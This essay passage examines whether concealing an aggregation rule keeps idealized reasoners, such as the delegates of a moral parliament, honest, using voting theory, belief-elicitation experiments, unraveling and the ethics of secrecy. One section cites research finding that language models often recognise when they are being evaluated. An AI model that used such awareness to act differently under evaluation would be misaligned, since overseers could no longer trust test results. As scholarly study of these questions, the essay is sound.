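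Gibbard's 1977 theorem also gives a general reason to doubt that uncertainty among ordinary voting methods could make such a reasoner sincere in every case. If the reasoner gives each method a fixed probability, the uncertainty is equivalent to a single lottery over the methods. By the theorem, that lottery can be strategy-proof only if it is a random dictatorship or sometimes selects an option that everyone ranks below another. An even chance of Borda or Strict Nanson meets neither condition, so misreporting must increase the reasoner's expected value for some rankings and valuations. This is true even with three candidates, where no misreport is sure to help.

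### When the obstacle is difficulty

Hiding the rule might also encourage sincere reports by making a good misreport hard to find. In *Manipulation Under Voting Rule Uncertainty*, Elkind and Erdélyi (2012) studied a voter who has a list of possible rules and wants a ballot that makes one chosen candidate the sole winner under all of them. Their examples include a department that asks graduate students to rank faculty applicants without explaining how the hiring committee will use the rankings, and a conference chair who collects rankings of borderline papers before deciding how to combine them.

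For many familiar rules, a longer list doesn't make the search much harder. The voter puts the chosen candidate first, then fills each remaining place in order with someone who, if ranked there, would still score below the chosen candidate under every rule on the list. If nobody qualifies for a place, no ballot will work. Elkind and Erdélyi prove that this procedure is reliable for any finite list drawn from Borda, plurality, similar scoring rules and several rules based on head-to-head contests. As far as they know, the procedure covers every classic rule that a single voter can easily manipulate when the rule is known.

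Other lists do make the problem hard. If the voter has to win under both Borda and Hare, the problem is NP-complete, so no known procedure solves every case in reasonable time as the number of candidates grows. That may stop an ordinary person or computer, but not the person in Christiano's scheme, who has unlimited computing power. With a handful of options, anyone could try every ranking.

Elkind and Erdélyi also describe a pair of rules that never elect the same candidate. One is Hare, and the other elects whoever comes next after the Hare winner on a numbered list of candidates. Each rule is hard to manipulate by itself, but deciding whether a voter can make a candidate win under both is trivial, because the answer is always no. Even a perfect reasoner could not do it, though it could still gamble on one of the rules.

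Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) studied a similar mixture of obstacles in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks of 26 sizes to vote strategically in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network learned under one of eight known voting methods. It received one voter's valuations of the candidates and one of six kinds of partial information about the other votes, such as which candidate wins each head-to-head contest, and produced a ranking to submit. The experiment limits what the voter knows about the other votes but not about the rule, so it bears only indirectly on hiding the rule.

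Networks could exploit Borda with partial information, even when they were given only who beat whom. They were much less successful against Hare, although an ideal manipulator with full information and unlimited computing power could exploit it quite profitably. Minimax and Split Cycle, which both rely on the margins in head-to-head contests, were the most resistant methods overall. When the researchers placed voters and candidates at random points on a plane, with voters preferring nearby candidates, even the best networks could not learn to manipulate either method profitably.

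The gap between the networks and the ideal manipulator reflects the manipulator's advantages in both information and computing power, so it doesn't show how much protection ignorance alone provides. A perfect reasoner with the networks' partial information could work out the expected value of every possible ranking and would do at least as well as the best network. Holliday and colleagues did not measure that reasoner's performance, so it isn't clear how much resistance would remain against it. Theoretical hardness did not guarantee protection even against the networks. Finding a successful manipulation of the Nanson method is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, but networks learned to profit from manipulating it in two of the three kinds of simulated election.

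Bakhtiari, van Ditmarsch and Saffidine (2018), in *How does uncertainty about other voters determine a strategic vote?*, distinguish knowing that some misreport would benefit a voter from knowing which one would. A voter might know that she could gain by misreporting in every situation she considers possible, yet have no single ballot that works in all of them. The same can happen with a concealed rule if each possible rule calls for a different misreport.

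Bakhtiari and colleagues also prove that, under plurality, a voter who knows only her own preferences can never know that she can gain by misreporting, because everyone else might share her preferences. This gives less protection against misreporting than it seems to. If everyone else did share her preferences, her favourite would win whatever she submitted, so misreporting would not hurt her. A perfect reasoner would ignore that possibility and compare the cases in which her ballot matters.

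### When hiding the incentives makes people more honest

The best experimental evidence for concealment comes from economics, where researchers often pay people to state their beliefs as probabilities. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested a popular payment scheme called the binarized scoring rule on University of Pittsburgh students, with about 60 in each group. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters told participants the chance that a randomly selected urn was the red one rather than the blue one, then asked them to report it. Any other number counted as a false report.

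A participant who reported a probability q for red won $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. When the true chance of red is 80 percent, a report of 0.8 has a 96 percent chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36 percent chance if it is blue, or 84 percent overall. Any other report has a lower chance of winning, but a small misreport makes little difference. A report of 0.7, for example, has an 83 percent chance.

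All participants were told that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. One group also saw the exact winning chances for each report they considered. Another group saw these chances and had a calculator that worked out the overall chance. The remaining group saw no figures.

| What participants saw | False reports, all rounds | False reports when the true chance was not 50 percent |
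|---|---|---|
| Exact winning chances | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| Exact winning chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| No figures | 21.7% | 20.3% |

So people reported more honestly when they knew less about the incentives. Only those who saw the figures tended to move their reports toward 50 percent. Participants in a separate group didn't see what their reports had earned until the end of each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.2 percent in the last two.

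Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, found that revealing the incentives of another elicitation method also increased false reports, and attributed this to misunderstanding. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of such experiments, concludes that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reporting in practice.

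These results are encouraging for anyone who wants honest answers from ordinary people, but they don't transfer easily to idealized reasoners. The scoring rule already rewards honesty, at least for someone who wants the best chance of winning the prize. For that person, hiding the figures only removed an opportunity to misjudge the incentives. A perfect reasoner with the same aim would report 0.8 with or without the figures, so hiding them would not help. Under the mean, by contrast, A has a real incentive to report 0, and an assurance that honesty serves A best would be false.

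Some of the false reports may not have been mistakes. One participant said that staying at 50 percent gave a 75 percent chance of the prize whichever urn it was. Someone who values having the same chance either way for its own sake may keep choosing 50 percent even after working everything out. When the true chance was not 50 percent, the calculator closed about two-fifths of the gap between the group with figures and the group without, though the improvement was only borderline statistically significant. This suggests that trouble with the arithmetic explains part of the gap. A deliberate preference for the middle, or indifference to such small penalties, may explain some of the rest.

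### Language models as voters

Experiments with language models could help separate confusion from strategy, because researchers can give a model explicit preferences and check every ballot it might have cast. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind. A model receives a ranking of the candidates to treat as its own, the other voters' ballots and one of five voting rules. It is told to be sincere, to be strategic, or to act as a civic-minded voter or an expert. A program then tries every ballot the model could submit and finds which ones would improve the result.

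The benchmark separately scores finding a profitable misreport, trying one that fails, and misreporting when nothing could be gained. The last would be a sign of confusion. The paper gives the design and some baselines but no results for actual models, so it does not show whether they vote strategically.

Researchers have some results on a related problem, matching participants to places according to the preferences they report. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), language-model agents that misreported their preferences under the Boston mechanism often got a better match. That mechanism fills places with those who list them first, and economists have long known that it rewards misreporting. Few agents gained by misreporting under EADA, a more elaborate procedure. The experiment could not establish whether the unsuccessful misreports came from misunderstanding the rules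 or from too much strategic reasoning.

The voter or agent knows the rule in both designs, so neither tests concealment. The voting benchmark could be adapted quite easily by giving the model a list of possible rules instead of the actual one. The program already tries every ballot under a given rule, so running it on each listed rule would identify the sure and safe manipulations. Researchers could then test whether a model that misreports under a known rule stops when it is unsure of the rule, and whether it stops for good reasons.

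### Beliefs that would keep a perfect reasoner honest

Even a perfect reasoner can have a reason to be sincere if the uncertainty set includes a rule under which misreporting would backfire. Holliday and Pacuit describe an extreme case. They take one voter and imagine, for each pair of candidates, a method that elects whichever of the two that voter ranks higher. If the uncertainty set contains all of these methods, the voter has no safe manipulation, because any false ranking reverses at least one pair, and the method for that pair would then elect the candidate the voter likes less. Holliday and Pacuit admit that these methods would be unreasonable by themselves.

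Random dictatorship is a more respectable rule that can also make sincere reporting A's best choice in the budget example. Suppose A adds it to the uncertainty set and considers the mean, the median and random dictatorship equally likely. Moving A's report one point away from A's true verdict of 40 moves the mean by a third of a point, so it brings the mean at most a third of a point closer to 40. Under random dictatorship, A's report decides the outcome with probability one third, so the same change increases the expected distance from 40 by a third of a point. The gain under the mean can at most cancel this loss, and misreporting never helps A under the median, so A does best to report 40.

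This argument works for groups of any size and doesn't depend on what the others report. It requires only that A considers random dictatorship at least as likely as the mean, and that every other rule in the set is strategy-proof. It doesn't conflict with Gibbard's theorem because the theorem allows people to rank the options in any order, whereas A always prefers results closer to 40 and minds each point of distance equally.

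That conclusion depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose A minds large misses disproportionately, so that the harm grows with the square of the distance. Under random dictatorship, a small misreport then does A almost no harm, because a result of 39 is nearly as good as 40. Under the mean, a sincere report would leave the result at 60 or 53.3, where each point closer to 40 reduces the harm much more. So A will always misreport at least a little if the mean has any chance of being the rule. With the same three rules equally likely, and the same beliefs about the others' reports, A's best report is about 34. This is still a misreport, but it is much closer to A's verdict than the 0 that A would report if the rule were certain to be the mean.

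## Can a capable reasoner work out a concealed rule?

A's honesty in these last examples depends on A thinking that the mean is unlikely, or no more likely than a random dictatorship. A designer who hides the rule can't count on A believing this, because A may also ask why the designer is hiding it.

Suppose A knows that the rule is either the mean or the median, and that the designer could have announced which one but didn't. A might reason as follows:

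1. The median is strategy-proof for A, B and C, so a designer who used it and announced it would get sincere reports.
2. If that designer kept quiet instead, someone might exaggerate in case the rule was the mean. So a designer using the median has nothing to gain from silence and possibly something to lose.
3. A designer using the mean has a good reason for silence, because reasoners who knew the rule would exaggerate.
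4. This designer has kept silent, so the rule is more likely to be the mean than A first thought.

With the beliefs about B and C used earlier, A reports 0 instead of 40 once the probability of the mean passes 3/11. How quickly silence takes A past that point depends on how often A expects designers to stay silent without needing to. Let p₀ be the probability A gave the mean at the start, and let s be the probability that a designer using the median would say nothing. If a designer using the mean would always say nothing, then after the silence A's probability for the mean is

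p = p₀ / (p₀ + s(1 − p₀)).

If A starts at 20 percent, A will misreport if s is below two-thirds. At 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 30 percent. Even at 1 percent, A will misreport if s is below about 2.7 percent, which means A is nearly sure that a designer with nothing to hide would have spoken.

The same reasoning applies to random dictatorship, which did the most to keep A honest in the earlier examples. A designer who intended to draw one report at random could say so and get sincere reports. Designers have the least reason to hide strategy-proof rules, which are the most useful rules to have in A's uncertainty set.

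### Unraveling

Economists call this pattern unraveling when it occurs in markets. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, independently studied sellers who know more about a product than buyers do. Suppose its quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and buyers pay whatever they expect it to be worth. If every seller stays silent, buyers pay 3, so sellers with quality 4 or 5 do better by proving it. A silent seller's product is then worth only 2 on average, so a seller with quality 3 also does better by proving it. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the seller with quality 2 follows. Only a seller with quality 1 gains nothing by disclosing it, so buyers can infer that a silent seller has the worst product. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect that any information a salesman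 withholds is unfavourable to his product.

The economists Hotz and Xiao state that the result requires a way to verify disclosures at negligible cost. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* makes a similar point about fraud laws, that sellers of better products gain by disclosing only because sellers of worse ones cannot truthfully make the same disclosures.

A designer who uses the median also has less reason to speak than a seller with a good product. The seller loses money whenever buyers can't tell good products from bad, but the designer loses nothing as long as the reasoners report sincerely anyway. If A starts at 20 percent and expects every designer to stay silent, A learns nothing from the silence and reports 40. That is A's honest report, so the designer using the median has no reason to reveal the rule.

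Unraveling isn't inevitable when A starts below 3/11. Universal silence can sustain itself, but so can a pattern in which designers using the median announce it and A takes silence as a sign of the mean. Even a small advantage to openness, such as making a decision easier to defend in public, would lead designers to announce their rule. If A starts above 3/11, universal silence can't last, because A will exaggerate and may lower the median from 40 to 30, which gives a designer using the median a reason to announce it.

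### What the list of possible rules gives away

A designer may tell voters which methods are possible without telling them which one is in use. In a footnote, Holliday and Pacuit point out that voters can sometimes infer the method from the list. With three candidates and six voters, voters who are unsure whether the method is Borda or Hare have a safe manipulation in fewer profiles than voters who know it is Borda, but in more profiles than voters who know it is Hare. A designer who intended to use Hare would therefore give voters a safe manipulation in more profiles by adding Borda to the list, so a sophisticated voter who knows these figures can infer that the designer intends to use Borda.

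Holliday and Pacuit conclude that a designer who expects such voters should hide the method only if the pair gives fewer opportunities for manipulation than either method alone. For safe manipulation there may be no such pair, as in the elections with seven voters, and hiding the method then doesn't help. For sure manipulation, Borda and Strict Nanson are such a pair. Designers who favour either method gain from that pairing, so a voter who sees it can't infer which method the designer favours.

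For other rules too, concealment resists this kind of inference only if every designer who might be hiding a rule would gain by hiding it. The pairing of the mean and the median fails this test because a designer who uses the median gains nothing by hiding it. A pairing that passes leaves the reasoner's initial probabilities unchanged, but those may still favour misreporting.

### Announcements that reasoners can't check

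A designer who wants to use the mean could try announcing the median. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies designers who may break the rules they promise to follow. Its main example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the object is worth to them. But if the highest bid is $100, the next is $80, and the auctioneer charges the winner $99, the winner can't tell that anything is wrong, because another bidder might have offered $99. Akbarpour and Li call this an innocent explanation, and they call a departure from the rules safe if everything each participant sees has one. They quote an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

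A set of rules is credible, in their sense, if the person running it prefers following the rules to any safe departure from them. They prove that, in a standard class of revenue-maximizing auctions where only winners pay, a design can have any two of three properties but not all three: bidders submit a single sealed bid, bidding honestly is always best, and the rules are credible. The second-price auction has the first two but isn't credible, because the winner's payment depends on bids that the auctioneer sees but the winner doesn't.

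A pooling rule has the same structure if the reasoners submit their reports privately. Suppose the designer says the rule is the median, receives honest reports of 40, 50 and 90 from A, B and C, and declares the mean, 60. A reported 40, but the median would have been 60 if B and C had both reported 60. B and C can each explain the result the same way, and the explanation works for any result. A designer who falsely announced the mean would be easier to catch. If C reports 100, the mean of three reports can't be below 33.3, so a result of 20 would show C that the designer had used some other rule.

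A capable reasoner will therefore discount a promise to use the median from a designer who would rather use the mean. This hurts honest designers too. If a designer who really uses the median can't prove it, A learns nothing from the announcement and keeps the starting probability p₀. A then reports sincerely to both designers if p₀ is below 3/11 and exaggerates to both if it is above. The lack of proof stops the unraveling, but it also gives the designer little control over what A believes.

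Akbarpour and Li assume that the auctioneer deals with each bidder separately, and note that the problem disappears if bids are public. Idealized reasoners who have deliberated together for years would probably know one another's verdicts, and would notice that 60 isn't the median of 40, 50 and 90. But simulated reasoners may never see the result, because the simulation can end as soon as they have reported. The designer can then depart from the announced rule in any way without being caught, so the reasoners can only consider beforehand what the designer would want to do.

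### Blanket silence and very long lists

A designer might decide never to disclose the rule, whatever it is. If A believes this, s is 1 and A can infer nothing from the silence. Such a policy can be reasonable. Holliday and Pacuit suggest that members of a hiring committee might endorse a chair's decision to leave them unsure which voting method will be used, if they consider every possible method acceptable and want less strategic voting. They add that the chair should fix the method before seeing the votes, so that the chair can't choose it to get a preferred result.

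However, A still has to estimate p₀, and can use both the designer's goals and the decision to adopt a policy of silence as evidence. A designer who, like Yudkowsky, wants strong preferences to count for more has little reason to use the median. A designer who expected to use only strategy-proof rules wouldn't need a policy of silence.

Making the list of possible rules too long for anyone to guess the right one may not keep A honest, because A needs to know only whether a lower report would tend to bring the result closer to 40. If B and C report 50 and 90, every weighted average that gives them any weight comes out above 40 when A is honest, so A gains by going lower under all of them. The weights affect only how much lower A should go. A list of a thousand weighted averages would therefore protect A's honesty no better than the mean alone.

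A longer list helps only if it includes rules that punish misreporting and A thinks someone would use them. The methods that Holliday and Pacuit invented to punish every false ranking don't help much, because a reasoner who asks which designer would choose one will give it a probability close to zero. The designer would have to be prepared to use such a method to keep it on the list.

### Opacity that agents understand

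The most reliable way to keep A from inferring the rule is to make the rule really uncertain. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, analyse a workplace where this works. They trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study every subject equally if they couldn't know which part of it the examiners would test. The candidates would do this even though they understand how the examination works.

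In the model, an employer wants an agent to put effort into two tasks in a balanced way. The agent finds one task easier, and only the agent knows which. If e₁ and e₂ are the efforts on the two tasks, an agent who finds task 1 easier bears a cost of

½(e₁ + λe₂)²,

where λ is above 1 and measures how much harder the other task is. The cost for the other type of agent is the same with the tasks swapped. The employer pays according to measured performance on each task, x₁ and x₂.

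If the employer announces equal pay rates for both tasks, each type of agent works only on the task it finds easier. The employer could pay more for the harder task, but doesn't know which task the agent finds harder. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't help, because a contract that pays a high rate for task 2, to encourage agents who find it hard, is even more attractive to agents who find it easy. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of simple, fixed-rate contracts can get both types of agent to work on both tasks.

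The employer can instead toss a coin between two pay formulas:

- w = α + βx₁ + kβx₂
- w = α + βx₂ + kβx₁

Here α is a fixed payment, β is the higher rate, and k is a number between −1 and 1 that sets how much less the other task earns. The agent knows both formulas and the odds, but has to choose how to work before learning which formula applies. An agent who neglects one task will earn little if that task turns out to carry the higher rate. An agent who dislikes risk can insure against this by spreading effort across both tasks.

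This protection exposes the agent to more risk, which the employer has to pay for. Ederer and colleagues show that a transparent contract is better if the agent has no private information, if the agent isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't care enough about balance. Opacity is better in several other settings, for example when the agent only slightly prefers one task and balance matters enough to the employer.

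The scheme can work even if the employer doesn't promise to toss a fair coin. Suppose the employer chooses the odds at the same moment as the agent chooses how to work. The two types of agent are equally common, so the employer expects equal performance on both tasks and doesn't mind which formula applies. If agents suspected the employer of favouring task 1, they would work harder on it, and the employer would then save money by paying the higher rate for task 2. The only stable outcome is an even chance of each formula, and a perfect reasoner can work this out without finding anything to exploit.

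The employer can keep the formula secret because they have no preference between the formulas, so A can't work it out by asking which one the employer would want. The designer in the budget example does have a preference, and hides the mean because it is the rule they want. Attitudes to risk also have different effects in the two cases. An agent who dislikes risk works in a more balanced way, whereas a reasoner in the budget example who minded large misses disproportionately had more reason to shade the report.

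### Could the designer announce the odds instead?

The coin toss suggests that any concealment that keeps a perfect reasoner honest is unnecessary. Once the reasoner has thought the matter through, its beliefs will match the true odds of each rule. If it is honest at those odds, the designer could announce them, draw the rule by lot and still get honest reports.

In the budget example, the designer could announce a lottery with a 49 percent chance of using the mean and a 51 percent chance of a random dictatorship. If each reasoner minds every point of distance equally, the earlier argument shows that all three do best to be honest. The result is then 60 with a probability of 49 percent, and 40, 50 or 90 with a probability of 17 percent each. A's and C's expected distances from their verdicts are the same as under a sincere mean, while B's rises from 10 to 13.4. Nobody has to hide anything,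 but the designer gets the preferred rule slightly less than half the time.

The objection is sound for a designer who hasn't yet chosen a rule, but less so for one who has. Suppose one designer in five uses the mean, the rest use the median, and none of them says which. A accurately gives the mean a probability of 20 percent and reports 40. A designer who uses the mean benefits from being mistaken for one who uses the median. That designer would lose nothing by truthfully announcing the proportion, but would lose a great deal by announcing their own rule or by holding a real lottery that selected the mean only a fifth of the time. Holliday and Pacuit make the related point that voters can be uncertain about the method even when the designer uses no chance process.

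They also see an advantage in a fixed method. After the vote, the designer can reveal the method and show how it led from the ballots to the winner. A designer who held a lottery can say only that the lottery came out that way, which some voters would find less satisfying.

The objection is also weak because good reasoning doesn't guarantee accurate beliefs. A project to settle a civilization's values might happen only once, so A would have no record of similar designers to learn from. A could reason faultlessly from limited evidence and still give the mean too low a probability. Concealment could then succeed, and announcing the rule would spoil it. But the designer would be relying on A's bad luck. A also knows how much the designer stands to gain from such a mistake, which is a reason for A to raise the estimate.

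The designer of Bostrom's parliament wants the incentives of a lottery without ever holding one. A delegate who sees why a real lottery is unattractive can infer that the designer would always rather count the votes. So q, the probability the larger bloc assigns to the option with the most votes winning, should rise toward 1, well above the one half at which that bloc stops compromising in the earlier example.

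Delegates who saw the results would learn even faster. Suppose the larger bloc has 60 of the 100 delegates, starts with q at only 1 percent, and fails to make a deal on a series of questions. Under a real lottery, its chance of winning nine votes in a row would be 0.6⁹, or about 1 percent. After nine straight wins, q is just over one half and the larger bloc no longer has any interest in compromise. Newberry and Ord were, if anything, too cautious in remarking that real delegates would see through the deception over time.

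The designer can preserve the compromise honestly by holding a real lottery slightly more than half the time. With q at 49 percent, the larger bloc expects 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.49 = 0.796 without a deal, so it prefers the compromise at 0.8. If the deal is binding, all 100 delegates vote for Z and the lottery makes no difference, so the lottery lowers average satisfaction only when there is no deal. Based on the ten-point loss in Heitzig and Simmons's simulations, holding it half the time would then lower average satisfaction by roughly five points. That loss seems modest, given that the parliament doesn't have to hide the rule from its delegates.

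### What long deliberation and copies add

None of these inferences is difficult. A person could work out the one about the mean and the median in an afternoon, and idealized reasoners may have years. Christiano's simulated person, who has unlimited computing power, could also model the people likely to have built the simulation and check which rules they would choose.

In HCH, Hugh has little time, but he can ask the machine how people will use his answer. The copy of Hugh who receives that question can ask who would build such a system, which pooling rules they would consider, and which of those they would prefer not to mention. HCH is meant to handle short questions like these. A designer who wants to hide the rule has to hide it from every copy, whatever question that copy receives.

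Large numbers of copies also give the idea more chances to come up, but only if they are asked different questions, since they are all Hugh and would respond to the same question in the same way. If 1,000 copies each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of thinking about the pooling rule, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 percent, but the copies aren't independent, so the chance is lower. A copy who notices something while estimating the cost of a project may also leave it out of the answer, and then the Hugh at the top never hears of it.

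Published proposals make concealment harder still. Newberry and Ord's report is public, so a delegate modelled on someone who had read it would know that the lottery is a fiction. A designer could choose people who had never come across such proposals, or remove their memory of them. That may not be enough, because Bostrom and Ord got the idea by thinking about how to combine conflicting views fairly, and idealized reasoners will probably think about that too.

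Research on language models gives some evidence about a related ability, recognizing an artificial situation while in it. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from real use, with 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1, compared with 0.92 for a simple human baseline. The models also did far better than chance at identifying what an evaluation was testing for.

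This result supports Christiano's expectation that a person in his scheme would soon realize that the situation was hypothetical. It is weaker evidence that a reasoner could infer the pooling rule. Test questions often have a recognizable style, and models have seen many of them in training, whereas a pooling rule need not leave any trace in the reasoner's question. The researchers also asked the models directly whether they were looking at an evaluation, while an idealized reasoner would have to raise the question unprompted. To work out the rule, the reasoner would also have to think about the designer's motives, and the experiment didn't test whether models can do that.

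### Making the reasoners less capable

If capable reasoners can work out the rule, a designer might use less capable ones. Economic models of unraveling show why this could work. Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014), in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness*, consider a seller whose product may have a harmful effect that some consumers have never thought of. The more of these unaware consumers there are, the less likely the seller is to disclose the effect. A buyer who doesn't know there is anything to disclose doesn't find the seller's silence suspicious, and a reasoner who had never thought of pooling wouldn't find the designer's silence suspicious either.

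However, hiding the rule from only some members of the group can be worse than failing to hide it from anyone. Suppose B and C never think about the rule and report 50 and 90, but A works out that it is the mean and reports 0. When everyone knew the rule, C's exaggeration offset A's. Now only A exaggerates, so the result drops to 46.7, and the designer has given extra influence to the most suspicious member.

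Making everyone equally unsuspecting would mean removing a good deal of knowledge. To infer the rule, A needs to understand averages and votes, see that people respond to incentives, and ask why someone would withhold information. A needs the same abilities to reach a sound verdict on many of the questions a designer might ask. Suppose the budget project is a hospital programme that will allocate money according to the needs hospitals report. A reasoner who can't conceive of anyone exaggerating a report will sincerely overrate the programme.

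The moral parliament has a similar difficulty because its delegates need to be clever enough to bargain. A delegate who can compare a compromise with the expected value of a lottery can also ask how likely the lottery is to take place.

A narrower restriction would block only thoughts about the pooling rule and leave the reasoners' general abilities intact. This would impair their reasoning less, but the boundary is hard to draw. A reasoner can reach the subject by thinking about elections, the ethics of deception, or the purpose of the exercise, and the designer would have to block each route or let the reasoner stop just short of the conclusion. A careful reasoner might notice that certain lines of thought never reach a conclusion, and would then have a new reason to wonder what the designer was hiding.

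## What is lost if the concealment holds?

If the designer overcomes these difficulties and the reasoners never learn the pooling rule, their reports may be sincere, but the verdicts they report may be worse. An idealized reasoner's verdict has authority partly because the reasoner knows more than a real person does, and concealment removes some of that knowledge or replaces it with a false belief.

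In the budget example, hiding the rule does no harm. A arrived at 40 percent by weighing the project's cost and benefits, which don't depend on whether the rule is a mean or a median. If A learned the rule, A might report 0 but would still think 40 was right. With other questions, however, even a reasoner who would never misreport needs to know the rule to give the right answer.

### When the right answer depends on the rule

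Suppose three reasoners must each approve or refuse an irreversible action. The action is as likely to be good as bad, and taking a bad action would be as serious a mistake as forgoing a good one. Each reasoner studies different evidence and judges the action correctly 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. All three want the action to go ahead if it is good and not otherwise.

The designer hides the pooling completely and tells each reasoner that they alone will decide. Each reasoner therefore approves if their own assessment is favourable, which is the right policy for someone deciding alone. When answers are pooled, whether this policy is right depends on the pooling rule, because a reasoner's answer matters only when it changes the result.

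Under majority voting, an answer matters when the other two reasoners disagree. Their assessments then cancel out, and a favourable assessment still means an 80 percent chance that the action is good. But if one approval is enough, an answer matters only when both of the others have refused. Two unfavourable assessments outweigh a favourable one, and the chance that the action is good is

0.8 × 0.2² / (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 0.2.

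The table gives the same calculation for each rule, assuming that the other two follow their own assessments.

| Actual rule | A reasoner's answer matters when | Chance the action is good, after a favourable assessment | Chance the action is good, after an unfavourable assessment | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | the others disagree | 80% | 20% | Follow the assessment |
| One approval is enough | both others refuse | 20% | 1.5% | Refuse either way |
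| All three must approve | both others approve | 98.5% | 80% | Approve either way |

The false belief is harmless if the designer uses majority voting. A bad action then goes ahead about 10 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if one reasoner decided alone. If one approval is enough, the same belief lets a bad action through 49 percent of the time. Reasoners who knew the rule would each be more reluctant to approve than someone deciding alone, though they couldn't all refuse every time, because their refusals would then carry no information.

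The designer could avoid the problem by asking each reasoner how likely the action is to be good, since that answer doesn't depend on the pooling rule. But the designer would then have to decide how high the probability must be before the action goes ahead. How much risk to run may be the kind of judgment the designer wanted from the idealized reasoners.

Whether to accept a compromise also depends on the rule. In the two-bloc parliament, the larger bloc accepts Z only because it believes a lottery will decide the vote. The designer can infer from its agreement that it prefers Z to a lottery, but not whether it would accept Z if it knew the actual rule.

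This may not matter for someone in Kira's position. Newberry and Ord describe a person torn between two moral theories and two options, where each theory strongly favours an option that is barely conscionable under the other. They think that, intuitively, neither option will do, and that a third option at least somewhat acceptable under both theories would be more appropriate. The delegates can find such an option by bargaining, even though they have a false belief. A designer who wants to know what people would endorse on reflection is worse off, because the people in the larger bloc endorsed Z only as an alternative to a lottery that was never going to happen.

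### Could the designer defend the secret in public?

Some philosophers think a principle is suspect if it depends on secrecy. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its maxim, the principle on which the person acts, is incompatible with publicity. He reasoned that if everyone would resist a principle once they heard it, this must be because it threatens them with injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's test applies specifically to political maxims, and passing it is necessary but not sufficient for a maxim to be right.

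A designer who secretly averages the reports seems to fail Kant's test, since announcing the rule would defeat the purpose of hiding it. But Kant's explanation doesn't fit this case very well, because A, B and C might all consider averaging fair and still exaggerate once they knew the designer was using it. Police have a similar reason not to tell drivers where unmarked cars are, even if most drivers support the policy, but they can announce that they use such cars.

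A designer can announce a general policy of not disclosing the rule, and the policy will still work. A policy of lying about the rule would stop working once reasoners heard of it, because they would no longer believe anything the designer told them about the rule. Kant's test therefore counts more heavily against creating a false belief than against silence.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), made publicity a condition on principles of justice. The people who choose the principles must assume that everyone will know them and know that others accept them. Yet these people choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own class, talents or idea of a good life. Rawls evidently saw nothing wrong with ignorance inside a thought experiment. His condition concerns the resulting principles, which real people will live under. But unlike Bostrom's delegates, who have a false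 belief about what their votes will do, Rawls's choosers know what their agreement is for.

The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick went much further in accepting secrecy. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that an otherwise wrong action may be right if done in secret, and that utilitarians should keep this opinion comparatively secret too. Bernard Williams called the view "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of colonial governors. He objected that it divides society into an elite who understand the real justification for a practice and a population who must not, so the elite cannot justify their actions to the people affected.

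Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They argue that consequentialism, the view that consequences determine what is right, does seem to imply that people should sometimes do in secret what they should not do openly. They think admitting this helps explain how someone can have good reason to accept consequentialism while disapproving of some of its implications. Brad Hooker notes in a reply, *Publicity in morality*, that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong consequentialist reasons for transparency in most circumstances. So even on their view, a designer would need to show that a hidden mean improves on the results of an announced median or lottery by enough to outweigh the general benefits of openness.

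Whether any of this applies to a thought experiment depends on who must not know the rule. *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) calls a theory esoteric if its truth would give some individuals sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it when deciding what to do. The moral parliament is not esoteric in this sense for Kira. She can believe it is the right way to decide and use it openly, since only her imaginary delegates don't know the rule.

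A designer who uses pooled verdicts to make decisions for other people is acting much more like a public institution, so it is reasonable to demand that the rule be public, even if the procedure includes thought experiments. The designer could tell living people the rule and hide it only from their idealized counterparts. But an accurate model of someone who has read the rule will remember it, so the designer would have to remove that memory or hide the rule from living people too. Hiding it from living people would bring back Williams's objection in full.

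### Approving the secret in advance

Secrecy is less objectionable if the people it affects have agreed to it. Holliday and Pacuit think a hiring committee might accept the chair's silence about the voting method, but concede that such secrecy may be implausible in a democratic political election. A project to settle a civilization's values is more like an election than a hiring decision, at least in how many people have to live with the result.

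Some people also might not agree to concealment. In the budget example, A and B both end up closer to their verdicts when everyone knows the rule and exaggerates, so they would vote against concealment if they already knew their verdicts. A person with an equal chance of being A, B or C would also vote against it, since the expected distance from their verdict is 20 with concealment and 16.7 without.

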